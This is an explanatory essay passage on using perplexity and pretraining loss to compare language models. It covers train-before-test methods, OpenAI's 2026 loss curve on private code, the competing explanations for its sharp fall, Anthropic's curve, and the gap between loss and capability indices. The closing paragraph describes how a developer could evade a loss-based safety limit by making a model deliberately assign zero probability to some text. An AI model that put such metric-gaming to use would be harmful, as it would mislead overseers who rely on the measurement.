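The newer models' original advantage seems to have come mainly from more practice at picking a letter from A to D. On HellaSwag and a science test called ARC, they had no significant advantage when the test compared the probabilities they gave to complete answers. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so leaked questions were probably not the main cause.

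The result still suggests some real improvement in methods, because newer models matched older ones even though many of them were trained on far more text per parameter than makes the best use of compute. But unadjusted scores can be very misleading. Adjusting them shrank the improvement in the best accuracy at each level of compute about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K.

Equal preparation could also reduce developers' incentive to train for a test. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, a leaderboard that tunes every model before testing ranks them by underlying quality. But the tuning takes compute, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note in the 2024 version of their paper that suitable training questions may be expensive or unavailable. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant for question-answering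 tests that needs no separate training set.

### Training on WikiText before the test

To make perplexities more comparable, a researcher could train every model on WikiText-103's 103 million training tokens before scoring it on the test articles. GPT-2 would then learn how Wikipedia articles usually begin and how WikiText formats them, which would remove much of its disadvantage.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran a similar experiment on new text in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They collected Wikipedia articles, arXiv papers and pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, all from 2025, and used 80% of each collection for extra training. Their 61 models ranged from GPT-2 to models from 2024. They left some Gemma models out of the perplexity comparison because the testing software gave unreliable scores for them, and measured the others in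 bits per byte before and after the extra training.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings as the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Between the three kinds of text, average tau rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, meaning that the share of pairs in the same order rose from 88% to 89%. On 24 question-answering and similar tests, the same kind of preparation raised average tau from 0.52 to 0.76.

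The match between training and test text may matter less for perplexity than for question answering. But the largest model was 200 times the size of the smallest. Size alone can keep rankings stable while match changes the gaps between models, and efficiency estimates depend on those gaps. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted only a small part of each model, and they suggest that incomplete adaptation may explain why rankings still disagree.

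Training on WikiText would probably leave part of the difference in place. A model can learn the form of a multiple-choice question from a modest number of examples, but WikiText's training portion is only about 3% as long as the English Wikipedia text in GPT-3's corpus. A model that has already learned from all of Wikipedia will know names, places and events from articles that WikiText leaves out. If its corpus included the 60 test articles, the extra training won't reliably make it forget them. Larger models may also learn more from the same extra text, which would change the slope used to convert loss into compute.

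In an invented example, two models trained with equal compute have losses of 3.00 and 2.80 before the extra training. On the twentieth-root curve, that difference looks like a fourfold gain in efficiency. After the extra training, their losses are 2.70 and 2.62, which looks like a 1.8-fold gain. The researcher has learned that familiarity with WikiText's form inflated the first estimate, but can't tell how much of the remaining gain comes from methods and how much from earlier exposure to the text.

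### Models from before 2019

Scoring an old model on new text requires its weights, the parameter values learned in training. Researchers rarely published weights before 2019, and many of the files have probably disappeared. Surviving weights would not help much with a 2026 news article or most of Paloma's domains, because early networks had small vocabularies and much of the text would become "unknown" markers.

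Researchers could instead rebuild an old network from its published description, with a new tokenizer and a cleaned corpus. Most of these networks are small enough to retrain with little compute. But this would measure the old design on new text, as the experiments on C4 did, and would not correct the original network's score.

Equal preparation is the only one of these remedies that can use the old published scores directly. Networks trained on WikiText-103 or Penn Treebank are already prepared, so a researcher would need the weights only of later models, such as GPT-2 and the open models that followed. The researcher would train these models on the benchmark's training text, then calculate their loss per word on the test text with its formatting unchanged. GPT-2's new score on WikiText-103 could then be compared with the perplexity of 18.7 that Baevski and Auli reported in 2018. The later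 models would still benefit from their earlier training on other text, but all the models would have been trained on text formatted like the test.

Limited access makes leading closed models hard to compare by perplexity. Zhang and colleagues point out that some commercial providers do not easily allow fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, calculating perplexity requires the probability of every token in a given text, which a service that returns only generated answers doesn't supply.

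## Do laboratories' private test sets solve the problem?

A company's unpublished code makes an attractive test set because web crawls can't collect it. News stories and encyclopedia articles may end up in training data after the next crawl, but unpublished code can stay out of public text for years, so the company can keep scoring new models on the same passages. The company can also score models whose weights it keeps secret, which outsiders can't do.

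Keeping a test set private only prevents its text from leaking into the training data. If the test set consists of a company's own code, a model trained on more code, or on code more like the company's, will still have a lower loss on it than an equally efficient model trained mostly on prose.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 base models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, and of one internal model. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but has not yet had reinforcement learning or other later training. The loss was measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company held out of training. OpenAI admits that the sample is small, according to the Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

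Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he considered the need for shared safety measures more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), points out that he did not say where the limits should lie or who would check the measurements. It also lists the published values:

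| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
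| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 |

If OpenAI calculated these losses with natural logarithms, which it does not specify, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The loss fell by less than 3% in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then by 14% in the next 11 months.

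### How sharp is the break?

Cotra and Denain of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the internal model because they plotted loss against release date, and that model has not been released.

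METR estimates that the factor of seven could be anywhere from roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Much of the uncertainty comes from the early years. A straight line through the eight models from before 2026 falls by 0.022 a year. Without GPT-3.5, it falls by only about 0.010 a year, which would make the later decline about 16 times as fast as the earlier one. The later line is fitted to only five models.

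Release dates also differ from training dates. The loss fell by 0.110 between the February and November 2026 models, which is 0.147 a year if OpenAI trained them nine months apart. If it had shortened the wait between pretraining and release by three months, it would have trained them 12 months apart, and the rate would be 0.110 a year. That would still be five times the earlier rate, so the wait would have to shrink by much more than three months to explain the break.

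### More code in the training text

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. One of his objections is that OpenAI measured loss on code, while developers have been training their recent models with more focus on code. This is the same distribution-match problem that arises with Wikipedia.

The effect can be large enough to matter. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training on the Pile instead of raw web pages lowered the loss on code by 40%, whereas OpenAI's loss fell by only 23% over its whole series of models. The comparison exaggerates what a change of mixture could do for OpenAI, whose earlier models had presumably already learned from a lot of code. But Tan and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 and Qwen3.5 shows that two real models can differ widely on code and hardly at all on encyclopedia articles.

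The first model after the break has the same score as GPT-5.3-Codex, a model named after OpenAI's coding assistant. The timing fits Ord's objection, though OpenAI has not disclosed how much code any of these models were trained on. Raschka, who welcomed the figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving, expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training text. On a test made of code, such gains would be hard to distinguish from those due to a better architecture.

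In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested the objection on models that anyone can download. He took the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured their loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the scores for differences in tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and using one instead of another hardly changed his estimate of how capability relates to loss. He concluded that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

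His result makes it less likely that loss on code has stopped tracking loss on other text, but it doesn't settle Ord's question. The models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict all kinds of text better. A strong correlation would therefore appear even if newer models had also gained an extra advantage on code, which is Ord's concern. Open models also may not have received the same training mixture as OpenAI's. A much better test would be a second curve for the same 14 OpenAI models, measured on private prose. If the loss on prose also broke sharply in early 2026, more code in the training mixture could not be the main explanation.

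### Other changes behind the scores

OpenAI excluded the test code from training, which prevents the most obvious kind of leakage. The training data could still contain near copies, because programmers reuse code between files and copy from public libraries. It also matters whether OpenAI trained its models on the rest of its codebase. A model trained on neighbouring files would have learned the company's function names and layout, much as a network trained on Penn Treebank's training portion learned the vocabulary of the Wall Street Journal. If OpenAI started training on its codebase recently, only its later models had in-domain training.

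The age of the test code could have a similar effect. If programmers wrote it in 2025 or 2026, it may use libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. That would favour the newer models and steepen the whole curve, but it would be less likely to cause a sudden break.

The tokenizer also changed between generations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used o200k, which has about 200,000. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the switch. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If o200k split the test code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 per cl100k token, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.036 instead of 0.009.

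An uncorrected tokenizer switch in 2024 would therefore make the trend before 2026 look too flat and the acceleration too sharp. It couldn't have caused the fall in 2026, but another switch that year, to a tokenizer that cuts code into more pieces, could have contributed. Measuring scores in bits per byte would rule out a tokenizer effect.

Every model predicts the same small sample, so if it happens to be unusually hard, all the scores rise together and the differences between them change much less. But a small sample may come from only a few projects, and a model could gain a lot from training text that happens to suit them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts that the curve's shape is an artifact but allows that it could be, given the small sample.

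### A backlog of research and larger training runs

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks that events at OpenAI explain most of the break. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. According to gw, people who follow the industry already knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years.

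On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. It then had far more computing capacity than its last successful training run had used, so it did a few progressively larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there would have been time for these runs if some overlapped. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out.

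OpenAI's own explanation is similar. In a footnote that 日本時事新聞 reports, Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-running investments in research and compute, and only part to automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI had also asked its pretraining staff where the important ideas came from. People had come up with all the ideas the staff named for GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and some credited it with an important insight.

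The published values are reasonably consistent with a backlog of research. GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models released around it, reached 0.876 in February 2025, and no released OpenAI model did better until a year later. If research from 2024 and 2025 only showed up in 2026, the factor of seven compares an unusually good year with unusually poor ones. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, about twice the rate METR fitted for the years before 2026.

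If the backlog account is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the old ideas and the spare capacity. The internal model's 0.732 shows no slowing, but it is a single value. The account is also compatible with Ord's objection, because a company finally applying two years of research would probably change its training text too.

### Why a loss curve without compute is not an efficiency estimate

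The simplified formula for the historical scores splits the yearly fall in loss into the contributions of more compute, better methods and better match, in that order:

yearly fall in ln L = s × (yearly growth in ln C) + g + hc

OpenAI's figures give only the left-hand side, which was about 2.4% a year before 2026 and about 19% a year afterwards. Estimating efficiency requires g/s, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute or the training mixtures.

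Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.888 to 0.761, a ratio of 1.167. On the twentieth-root curve, that equals a 22-fold increase in compute. How much of it to credit to better methods and better-matched text depends on how much more compute OpenAI actually used:

| Compute for GPT-6.2 Astra, relative to GPT-5.2 | Remaining gain, slope 1/10 | Remaining gain, slope 1/20 | Remaining gain, slope 1/40 |
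|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.7× | 22× | 480× |
| 3 times as much | 1.6× | 7.3× | 160× |
| 10 times as much | 0.5× | 2.2× | 48× |

If compute grew tenfold and the steepest of these slopes applied, OpenAI's methods would have become half as efficient during the fastest fall in the series. The slopes of 1/20 and 1/40 come from models tested on newspapers and Wikipedia, so the right slope for OpenAI's code could be different. OpenAI could measure it by training one design at several sizes and scoring each model on the test.

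Comparing models' losses without accounting for compute can mislead. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, and two months later GPT-4.1 had a loss of 0.902. The likelier explanation is that GPT-4.5 was larger, but a reader who assumed equal compute would conclude that OpenAI's methods had suddenly become worse.

Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would show whether the 2026 models lie below the line that the earlier models follow. If they did, either the methods or the training text had improved. To tell which, OpenAI would have to train an old design on the new text, as Patel and Han did with small open models.

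### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which reports the company's own pretraining loss over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on dividing compute between parameters and text. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

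The two companies measured their models on different data, so the curves don't show whose models predict better. The curves' shapes are easier to compare. If Anthropic's tokenizer made every loss 1.3 times as high as OpenAI's would, the rates before and after 2026 would both be 1.3 times as high, and their ratio would stay the same. This holds only if neither company changed its tokenizer or scoring partway through. The test text still matters, because a change in the training mixture may affect one company's test results more than the other's.

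METR compared the shapes of the two companies' loss trends in an update to its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

This modestly supports gw, because a backlog at OpenAI would flatten and then steepen OpenAI's curve without affecting Anthropic's. The backlog would not explain the smaller acceleration at Anthropic, which could have come from larger computing clusters, help from AI in research, or a shift in training text at both companies.

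### Why capability scores show a different trend

If better prediction makes models more capable, a sharp fall in loss should come with a jump in capability. METR found no break in early 2026 in either its own METR Capability Index (MCI) or Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Capability growth had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the best ECI scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that OpenAI's models were responsible. Anthropic's models had a similar twofold speed-up in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

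In the clearest example, from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss on OpenAI's test (0.904 and 0.902) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the capability gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability but barely changed the loss.

Other changes coincided with the one in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers also began using more compute to run models, and that models began writing out their reasoning. One of its four measures, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

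In a research note of December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a possible explanation for the mismatch. They think models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens. A model that gets more out of a long chain of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better. The balance between the two abilities has varied over time among OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. Gains in reasoning could therefore have driven the rise in the indices through 2024 and 2025, with gains in prediction making up more of the progress in 2026. METR reviews such notes less than its research reports.

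Ord's objection would explain the missing break just as well. If the 2026 models predict OpenAI's code better mainly because they learned from more code like it, there is no reason to expect a sudden jump on a broad set of benchmarks. Testing models without letting them write out their reasoning could help decide between the two explanations. If METR's hypothesis is right, models that must answer immediately should have improved unusually fast in 2026 on many kinds of tasks.

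Some of OpenAI's findings suggest that the fall in loss partly reflects better models. The company reported on November 10 that models with lower loss are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, according to 日本時事新聞. Pachocki also says that breakthroughs in an internal evaluation on unsolved mathematics problems began once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mathematics is fairly different from the company's code, so more familiar code is unlikely to explain the whole fall in loss. The evidence does not show how much of the fall it explains, and the later models may also have had better reinforcement learning.

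Ivanov estimated how much capability can improve without a change in loss. He predicted each open model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued if loss had stopped falling. Ivanov doubts the figure would apply reliably to closed models under a limit, where developers would put more effort into everything except pretraining. Kaplan raises the same concern about reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

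A limit might also lead companies to prefer a higher loss, whereas at present a lower loss makes them look good. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. An outsider who can see neither the test text nor the base model could not detect a subtler version of this trick.
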